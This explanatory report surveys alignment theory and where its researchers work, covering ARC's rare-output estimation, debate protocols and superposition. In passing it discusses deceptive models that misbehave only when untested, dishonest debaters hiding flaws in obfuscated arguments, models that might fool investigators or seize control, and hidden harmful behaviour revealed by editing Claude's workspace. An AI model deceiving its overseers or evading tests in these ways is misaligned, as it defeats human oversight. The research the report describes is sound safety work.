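Timaeus, founded in 2023, works with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory concerns a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss, which measures how badly it performs. It asks how quickly the good settings run out as one demands a loss closer to the best possible. If V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

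V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient.

In a toy model with two parameters, a and b, and a loss of a² + b², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε. λ is the exponent of ε, so here it is 1. If the loss is only a², then b can take any value, and the good settings form a strip with a width of 2√ε, so λ is ½. When ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the disc's area shrinks a hundredfold, but the strip's shrinks only tenfold. A low λ therefore means that many settings work almost equally well, which is a precise way to call a solution simple.

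Watanabe showed how simplicity competes with accuracy in Bayesian learning, an idealised method that weighs every possible setting by how well it explains the data. With n examples and an average loss of L, the method favours the region of settings with the lowest value of

n · L + λ · ln n

Suppose one solution has a λ that is 50 higher than another's (an invented number). With 1,000 examples, its loss per example must be 0.35 lower than the other's for it to be preferred. With a million examples, 0.0007 is enough. As data accumulate, the favoured solution can therefore switch from a simple one to a more complicated one, and the switch may be sudden.

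In 2024, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and colleagues, several of them at the University of Melbourne, looked for such changes by training a small language model with two layers and about three million parameters. They estimated λ near the model's current settings as training went on, used the shape of the resulting curve to divide training into stages, and examined what the model had learned in each. Early on it learned which words tend to follow each other, and then longer common phrases. Later it developed the parts it needed to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the text, so that after one "Harry Potter" it would expect "Potter" the next time it saw "Harry".

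This was a test on a trained network, run by the theory's own supporters. It shows that λ can reveal a change inside a model that is easy to miss from the loss curve alone, but not that the theory could have predicted which ability would appear. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which changes their settings step by step, and it is an open question how far Watanabe's results for Bayesian learning apply to it. Any safety use depends on the answer, because supporters hope to notice, or even prevent, a dangerous change while a model is still in training.

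### A fractal in a small transformer

Simplex made the kind of prediction that Timaeus could not. Adam Shai, a former experimental neuroscientist, founded it with the physicist Paul Riechers. They started from a theory in physics of how best to predict a sequence whose source has hidden states.

In an example with invented numbers, a machine is always in state A, B or C and prints a letter at each step. In any state it prints the matching letter 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It then has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. An observer who sees only the letters starts with a belief of one third for each state. After the letter A, the observer's belief is 80% for state A and 10% for each of the others. Because the machine may then move, the belief becomes 73% for A and 13.5% for each of the others. If the next letter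 is B, the belief shifts to about 38% for A, 56% for B and 7% for C.

Each belief is a point in a triangle with one state at each corner, and every sequence of letters leads to a point. For some machines these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and Riechers reasoned that a network trained only to predict the next letter would do best by tracking the belief, so the same pattern should exist inside it.

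In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Sarah Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on letters from such a machine. They then looked for a flat projection of its internal activity that matched the triangle. The points formed the predicted fractal, which was absent before training and sharpened as training went on. For a second machine, some different beliefs give the same odds for the next letter. The network still represented those beliefs differently, so it was storing more than its prediction of the next letter.

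This is a better test than most of those from the neuroscience institutes, because the theory predicted a detailed shape and the network could easily have had a different one. The people who made the prediction also ran the experiment, but anyone with a computer can repeat it. However, Shai and his colleagues could draw the fractal in advance because they had built the machine that printed the letters. Nobody knows the hidden states behind the text on the internet, so although the theory still suggests that a commercial language model should have some geometry of beliefs, no one can draw it in advance and check.

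### Why Christiano left OpenAI

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the main architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they would rank highly. He left in January 2021 to found ARC. He told TIME that he left mainly because he wanted to return to theory, the subject of his doctorate. He had spent four years on experiments because hardly anyone was doing experimental alignment work, and OpenAI was a good place to start it.

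Christiano gave two smaller reasons for leaving OpenAI. Several of his collaborators were leaving to found Anthropic, so he had less to gain from staying. He had also thought "a little bit" about policy, since he expected outside pressure on the companies to matter and wanted some of it to come from people who weren't seen as being on the companies' side. In his *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that spring, he said OpenAI wasn't the best place for conceptual work. He didn't think everyone should leave, and argued that the companies would need strong internal teams to put new ideas into practice.

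He wanted colleagues who worked mainly on theory, while OpenAI's main business was building models. He was not complaining that OpenAI had stopped him from doing theory. His motive was similar to that of the Gatsby Unit's founders.

ARC began with one person, Christiano, who saw a good chance that his theoretical work would bring big improvements in alignment "within the next few years" and that leading companies would adopt those improvements. For a time, a team at ARC also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that team became a separate organisation, METR, and ARC went back to theory.

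### An output that sampling would miss

ARC wants to estimate how often a network will do something from its weights (the parameters that connect its units) instead of by running it and counting. A toy network shows the difference. Its input is 20 coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Unit A adds up the first ten flips and switches on only if the total is above 9.5, so it needs ten heads. Unit B does the same with the other ten. The network misbehaves only when both units are on.

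Someone could run it on 65,536 random inputs. Each unit would come on about 64 times, but there is a 94% chance that both would never be on together. The tester would probably conclude that the network is safe. Reading the weights leads to a better answer:

1. Unit A needs ten heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.
2. Unit B also needs ten heads, with the same probability.
3. The two units have no inputs in common, so their probabilities multiply, which gives 1 in 1,048,576.

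Such arguments usually go wrong at step 3. If unit B reads flips 6 to 15 instead, the two units share five flips and need only 15 heads between them. The true probability is then 1 in 32,768, which is 32 times the product. The overlap is visible in the weights, so a careful argument can allow for it. In a real network, thousands of units overlap in complicated ways, and ARC needs a method that assumes independence by default and corrects that assumption wherever the weights give a reason to.

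Rare outputs matter for safety because a deployed model may handle far more inputs than its developers test. A deceptive model might also misbehave only when it detects signs that it is no longer being tested.

### The 2024 test on language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, reported ARC's first test of the idea on trained language models. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish word fragments. For each combination, they chose 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model would output between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs through each model, but limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

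Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that trigger the rare output. In the coin example, a tester could load the coins to land heads 90% of the time. Twenty heads would then come up in about 12% of trials. The tester would weight each success by the ratio of its probability with fair coins to its probability with loaded ones, which again gives 1 in 1,048,576.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, was closer to ARC's theory. It recorded the model's internal activity just before the output and split each record into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Finally, it counted how many of these would produce the rare token.

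Every method beat ordinary sampling, though a simple bell-curve baseline did so only barely. Both kinds of search did better than the method based on independence. Wu and Hilton still prefer to develop the independence method, because a search can detect an output only by finding an input that produces it. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that nobody can run backwards. Finding an input that yields a particular output is hopeless, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Training a model against the results of a search is also just adversarial training, which developers already do.

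The set-up was very different from a real danger. The tokens in each input were chosen independently, and the "behaviour" was a single token, which a developer could block, whereas a harmful plan would take many steps.

Two researchers at Johns Hopkins University have since tried the same problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how ARC scored the methods. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the score was

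p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The scoring rule gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, and the search methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

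Parulekar and Liu also offer a new method, which estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If half of the cases survive each of 20 stages, the estimate is ½ multiplied by itself 20 times, or about one in a million. When errors in either direction were penalised about equally, the new method did better than ARC's independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised heavily, ARC's method could do better because it tends to estimate too high. They attribute this bias to the method's assumption that uncorrelated parts of a network's activity are independent, which need not be true. Outsiders could do this work because ARC had published its code and the models were public.

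### A retreat to random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to simpler networks with random weights rather than larger language models, according to the summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a new and more concrete goal for 2025: to beat random sampling at predicting what a network outputs. ARC conjectures that anything one can estimate by sampling can be estimated at least as well by reasoning about the network's structure.

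The first big result came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are basic networks made of successive layers of units. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs independently follow a standard bell curve, the total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. This calculation needs no samples, whereas an estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by 0.29.

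After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so the ARC team's algorithm tracks extra statistics, called cumulants, which describe how the values vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. The algorithm updates them layer by layer until it reaches the output. The team proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of the algorithm reduces the computation needed, compared with sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width.

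The experiments used networks 256 units wide. In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had an error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of computing. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. Using as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, its typical error was under 30% for outputs as rare as one in 570,000, which would almost certainly not appear in that many samples.

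These networks were untrained, so their weights contained no hidden structure to find. Wu and colleagues say their guarantees hold only for random networks, and that handling trained ones will probably require information about how the training went. They also used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, though this was slightly less efficient than the standard method.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned the problem into a public contest, inviting anyone to improve on its algorithms (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The prizes total more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). In June 2026 the organisers increased the target network's depth from 8 layers to 32, and ARC's own method is weakest on deep networks.

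The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has collected some very small trained networks in *AlgZoo*, all with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC cannot yet predict the performance of one with 432 parameters from its weights as well as sampling can, and says it would consider doing so "a major research breakthrough". A frontier model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger than that network.

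### Is there enough time?

Christiano, who had gone to work on AI safety for the US government, returned to run ARC in 2026 and still advises the government one day a week. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he says he expects the organisation to grow quickly and advertises for an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible. The UK AI Security Institute has funded part of the recent work. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee, so he now helps oversee OpenAI, which he had left, although he had wanted not to look like a company partisan. ARC remains separate from OpenAI.

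He rests the plan on two assumptions. The first, which he considers very likely, is that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally find. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so if training can produce an ability, a similar automatic search can explain it. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10%.

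One response to odds like these is MIRI's decision to give up most of its technical work. In defence of ARC's work, Christiano starts from a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. If that happens, he expects governments and companies to gain months or years by slowing down, not decades, and to be in crisis during that time, so a fallback would already need to be well advanced. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, a reduction he thinks few projects of its size can match.

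Some readers of the post doubted its premise. One argued that existing methods had not aligned even existing models, so it made no sense to give them a 70–80% chance of continuing to work. Christiano explained in replies to comments on *Returning to ARC* that by "working" he meant getting useful labour from an AI without a takeover, and that developers could push today's methods much harder. He admitted that this is one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. If the methods are adequate and the danger is that companies will apply them badly, a talented researcher may do more good by helping to apply them.

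Another reader doubted that a complete explanation of a model would settle whether it is aligned, because alignment depends on what people want and on the situation, and neither is in the weights. Christiano had already partly addressed this in an exchange about chess programs. If a program stopped trying to win, an ARC explanation would never include a statement of that, but the estimated chance of winning would fall. Similarly, one could estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump if a model began to seize control. He conceded that dealing with a model able to fool the investigators would require a further philosophical solution.

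The objection about scale has no such reply yet. Christiano wrote that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining a chess program would probably be as hard as explaining a language model. He doesn't think other interpretability researchers can fully explain such networks either. ARC's target is precise enough for it to recognise failure, which protects it from wasting decades. It is prepared to drop any method whose computation grows faster than that of training, and Christiano thinks that if the whole approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

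## What have theorists inside AI labs produced?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wrote *AI safety via debate* at OpenAI, nearly three years before Christiano founded ARC. The paper proposed that two AIs argue in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them. All three researchers have since left OpenAI, but theorists elsewhere are still fixing problems in the proposal. Another influential theory, about how a neural network can store more concepts than it has neurons, came from Anthropic, which Dario Amodei now runs.

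### An argument that a novice can judge

Developers often train AIs on human ratings, which stops working once people can't tell whether an answer is good. In the basic debate game, two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

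Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of every consideration, because a debater with a better objection would have raised it. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

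"AI Safety via Debate" used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computation needs, to work out how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. A computation counts as fast if it takes polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows like n² or n³ with the size n of the problem, rather than like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about a 1 followed by 30 zeros. A fast judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI proposes a solution and the judge checks it, they can handle NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If two AIs debate and both play perfectly, the judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

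Suppose, for example, that Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She also has to say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the correct figure, 41,538, she is claiming 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many, and Bob points to that half. She then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

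The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and its judge is an algorithm. The paper's one experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. Two AIs revealed a few pixels of an image to argue about which handwritten digit it showed. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four pixels from 48.2% to 85.2%. But the debaters could reveal only real pixels, whereas in most arguments people can also misstate the evidence.

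### The mistake nobody could find

OpenAI then tried debate on people. Irving hired Beth Barnes, who had people argue about the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the background. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them, but there was one she could not stop. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, and neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake, and could not identify it when the dishonest one asked.

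Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A precise mathematical example is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the product is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, which is why RSA encryption uses such numbers. To argue that the number is prime, Alice can divide the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claim that each range contains no factors. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which one.

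Irving and his colleagues could not have found this problem from the 2018 theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power can always find the factors. They therefore gained a lot from working with someone who ran experiments. However, Barnes needed people and physics questions for her experiments, not OpenAI's models, so another employer could have paid for the same work.

### Two repairs

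Irving moved to DeepMind, and in *Why I joined AISI* he describes leading an alignment team at each company. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In their version, an honest debater who works in polynomial time can beat a dishonest one with unlimited time. They treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers a question in one step but whose workings nobody can inspect. The classic theorems about using a weak computer to check a powerful one's work fail when that work depends on an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that competition between two AIs overcomes this limitation.

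Their example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Alice writes the contract and every step of the reasoning that justifies it. Bob points to a wrong step if there is one, and a person judges only that step. If there are 5,000 steps and an expert needs two minutes for each (invented numbers), checking them all would take about 167 hours, while judging the disputed one would take two minutes. The team also extended the proof to human judges whose answers vary, and verified this extension with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

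Since Alice has to write everything out, she cannot hide a mistake behind a claim that nobody can check. But debate then takes a lot of work. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works, whereas in the prime-counting debate she only had to defend one half of the numbers at a time.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting problems into parts and gave Bob a different job. He no longer has to find the false claim, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, she gains the difference if the claim is true and loses Bob's whole probability if it is false. With a factor hidden in one of ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks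 one at random and says that 90% is too low, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She makes no profit, and Bob never has to find the factor. She could profit only if she knew more about where the factor is than Bob's probabilities reflect, and the 2025 paper proves that Bob can prevent this with somewhat more computation than she uses. In the full protocol, they repeat this for several rounds, and a person judges only the last round.

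The extra computing is modest only if Alice splits each problem into very few parts. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

Bob could also abuse his job by doubting everything, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number, ρ, to measure how much such doubts can affect the conclusion. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove that majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps and all of them must be right, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%.

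The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Fragile arguments might therefore give an AI very little reward to learn from, even when they are correct. If every workable version of a correct argument is too fragile, the protocol rejects the argument.

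An earlier version of the theorem defined fragility in a way that made the main result wrong. Three co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and the team released the corrected version in July 2026.

### The same theory under new employers

Irving did his part of the 2025 work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and has since co-founded the non-profit Resolution. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras are still at Google DeepMind. Work on the theory has continued beyond the lab where it began, partly because anyone can build on the published definitions and proofs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came from a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, funded by an Australian government department. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI convinces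 the judge without an opponent.

But much of the work still depends on Irving. He co-wrote the 2018, 2023 and 2025 papers, as well as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how debate could support an argument that an AI system is safe. The theory's survival shows that a theorist can take this kind of work from one employer to the next, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI or DeepMind would have continued it without him.

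The theory has also advanced further than the tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite some positive signs from experiments in which language models both debate and judge. But Irving says that models' accuracy decays after only a couple of turns, while people can debate for hours, so these experiments don't yet test the long debates in the theorems. Even after the 2025 paper, he says "we don't have a good solution" to the problem of obfuscated arguments.

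The judge may be another weak point, since the theorems treat human answers as the standard of truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026, argues that this is a real problem. In its experiments, an AI writes speeches that use different styles of reasoning but keep the same facts, stance and conclusion. If changing the style alone can change the verdict, giving the honest debater more computing power will not solve the problem.

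### Five features in two numbers

Debate doesn't require anyone to look inside the AI, whereas interpretability researchers try to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings. They had hoped to start with single neurons. In some image-recognition networks, a neuron responds to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. In large language models this seems to be rare, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

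Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, nearly all of them at Anthropic, built networks small enough to show why. One of them takes in the strengths x of five features, squeezes them into two numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover all five:

y = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

W gives each feature a direction on a flat surface, like a hand on a clock, and b is an adjustment that the network learns. A flat surface has room for only two directions at right angles. If the features are present most of the time, the trained network stores only the two most important ones. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

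The table shows the calculation for the pentagon, with arrows of length 1 and b set to −0.31. The reading for each feature is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the active feature's arrow. If two features are active, the network adds the two cosines.

| Feature | Reading with only 1 active | Final output | Reading with 1 and 3 active | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
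| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network identifies it correctly, and longer arrows would bring the output back up to 1. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the network misses both and outputs feature 2, which is inactive. If each feature is active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in about 8% of cases, so the network rarely makes such mistakes. If each is active half the time, this happens in 81% of cases, and storing all five is no longer worthwhile.

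A real network has far more room, because although a space with n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues point out that the idea was not new and resembles neuroscientists' work on how populations of neurons jointly represent something. They wanted to show it happening in a network they could understand completely, and warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Anyone can reproduce some of their results in an online notebook, so the work did not depend on Anthropic's computing power, although the question came from the company's research on larger models.

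### From the toy model to Claude

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic's researchers looked for such features in language models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list. They first found thousands of features in 512 neurons of a one-layer model, then extracted millions from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. These results fit superposition, but the method is designed to find sparse features that add together, so it is not a neutral test of whether the model works that way.

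Researchers are still trying to understand and measure superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure it and connects it to how easily small changes to an input can fool a network. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) starts from the observation that trained toy models use nearly all their capacity and proves how their features must therefore be arranged. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) treats all features as equally important and distinguishes partial from full representation. For example, with five features in two dimensions, two opposite pairs would represent only four of the features, while a pentagon would represent all five. The last two papers explain the toy model better but leave open how much of a commercial model works the same way.

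In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which borrows a theory from neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious processes, and a person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can use. The team looked for something similar in Claude with a tool they call the Jacobian lens.

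The lens finds a direction in the model's internal activity for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. It estimates how a small push to the activity in one layer changes the model's tendency to output that word, now or later, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. For example, if a push raised the score for "France" by 0.6 in one prompt and 0.2 in another but lowered it by 0.2 in a third, the average would be 0.2 (these numbers are invented). Averaging separates what the model is generally disposed to output from what it happens to output in one context.

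As in the pentagon, there are more of these directions than dimensions, and only a few are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues assumed that activity is a sum of sparse features, so they used the main idea of 2022 more than they tested it. When they suppressed the workspace, Claude still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the workspace, the model can use it to recall France's capital, currency or continent. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the workspace, and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that otherwise stayed hidden. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between activity and behaviour, because the team changed the activity and observed the effect.

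In its basic form, the lens misses concepts that don't fit in a single token (a word or piece of a word), and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The team also doesn't claim that Claude has everything the brain theory describes. That theory relies on signals that loop back between brain areas, while signals in a language model pass through the layers in one direction.

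Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the brain theory, helped to shape the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, during which the team changed its paper partly in response to their questions. Outside theorists could therefore influence a lab's work before publication, although Anthropic chose whom to invite.

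### When the company wants something else

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that safety had come second to products, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more closely into the rest of its research.

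The team did a lot of experimental work, so its closure is not evidence about theory in particular. But the closure does show that an embedded group can lose its resources long before a promised term ends, as the cognitive neuroscientists at Janelia did.

In late 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team would now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are practical tests that stand in for the real goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to control whether Claude recognised that it was being tested. Simply pushing the model's internal activity in one direction had worked better than more complex methods. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reported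 that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of interpretability probably dead.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that curiosity-driven exploration can be very effective but warns that researchers can get stuck in "rabbit holes". It advises them to set a time limit and then check the result on a proxy task. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model.

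Critics think these rules will push out the work that leads to understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers have the extra work of looking inside a model but compete with methods that skip this step, so the projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have worked badly under a ten-year deadline.

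The DeepMind team's reasons for the change are scientific, and it recommends the same approach to academics, so the change does not prove that the company pushed for it. ARC faces the same technical difficulties but has kept the more ambitious goal, which it can do because it needs to convince only its funders that the goal is worth pursuing.

### What a lab offers and what it costs

Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any theory. He thinks they trust experiments because experiments have worked for decades, and that they find it hard to act differently even when they say they want to. He has an interest in making this argument because he is recruiting theorists for Resolution. His co-authors at Google DeepMind are also a partial exception to it. The founders of Resolution also describe a "pull to uniformity", in which researchers who join a lab to try something different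 get drawn into urgent work on current models.

The same founders say that joining a lab would have solved several problems, such as getting access to models and seeing how companies train them. They expect companies may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who lack strong security. Resolution therefore wants to raise $100–150 million at first and have 40 to 80 staff within two years. That is a lot for a theory group, and much of the money would pay for AI systems to automate research. But a job in a lab does not guarantee enough computing power, as Leike's complaint shows.

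Working on a company's models can also change what a theorist believes. At DeepMind, Irving's team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team later trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving cites this as one reason he doubts that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to superintelligent ones, which is the problem Resolution wants theorists to study.

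Limits on publication don't seem to have held back research on debate or superposition much. DeepMind released its Lean proof, and Anthropic has made readings from the Jacobian lens available for open-source models. But readers can't tell from published papers how many others a company held back. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. Its founders also expect to find evidence that alignment is difficult, and believe "it is easier to be loud from the outside" about such results. OpenAI did let Barnes publish an unwelcome result on a public forum in December 2020. This was the obfuscated arguments problem, a serious flaw in debate, which the company's own staff had proposed. No product depended on debate at the time, so publishing the flaw did OpenAI little harm.

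## How far does the neuroscience comparison carry over to alignment?

Alignment research involves no animal care, but the five features that distinguish the Gatsby Unit from Janelia also distinguish working at ARC from working as a theorist at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

| Feature | ARC | Theorist at an AI lab | Fit with neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Outside funders, including the UK AI Security Institute | The company, from investors and customers | Good for ARC, weaker for the lab, since Janelia and the Allen Institute are non-profits |
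| Who hires and promotes | ARC | The company | Good |
| Who chooses the problem | ARC | Researchers, within the company's priorities | Good |
| Who controls the data | Nobody for small or open models, the companies for frontier models | The company | Poor |
| Where people sit | Outside the labs | Among the people who train the models | Good |

The neuroscience comparison fits alignment poorly on access to data, and this difference matters a lot. ARC can run many of its own experiments, while the Gatsby Unit usually needed another group's laboratory.

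### What a host gives and takes

In both fields, theorists embedded in research institutes or AI labs see data early, as the Allen Institute's modellers and the Anthropic team that developed the Jacobian lens did. But early access mattered less for the AI labs' best-known theories, debate and superposition, because neither needed a large model.

The pressure to serve the host's programme also looks similar at Janelia and in DeepMind's interpretability team. Outsiders can feel the same pressure once they work inside a lab. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is about to study OpenAI's training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers.

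The two fields are less alike in how much researchers depend on one employer. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team early, much as Janelia dropped its cognitive programme. But a mouse researcher who leaves Janelia needs a new laboratory, while Irving could continue his work on debate at each new employer with little more than the published proofs. A theorist who studies one company's unreleased models would lose far more than Irving by leaving.

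### A host that sells what it studies

An AI company could lose a great deal if one of its theorists showed that its next model was unsafe to release, whereas HHMI would lose no customers if a theory of place cells turned out to be wrong. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Whether or not that is true, any company with a product to sell faces that temptation.

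Anthropic can also change the models it studies, which Janelia cannot do with a mouse. If a theorist there finds a better way to train Claude, colleagues can use it in the next model, while an outside theorist first has to persuade them to use it.

A theorist whose result might delay a product is better off outside AI companies, though firm protection for employees who report bad news would weaken the case for staying outside. A theorist with a method nearly ready for use is better off in a company's lab, but would have less reason to join if companies readily adopted methods from outsiders.

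### Four months behind the frontier

Companies keep the weights of their most advanced models private, but some developers publish theirs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate dates from May 2026, and in late November it was still Epoch's latest figure for general ability.

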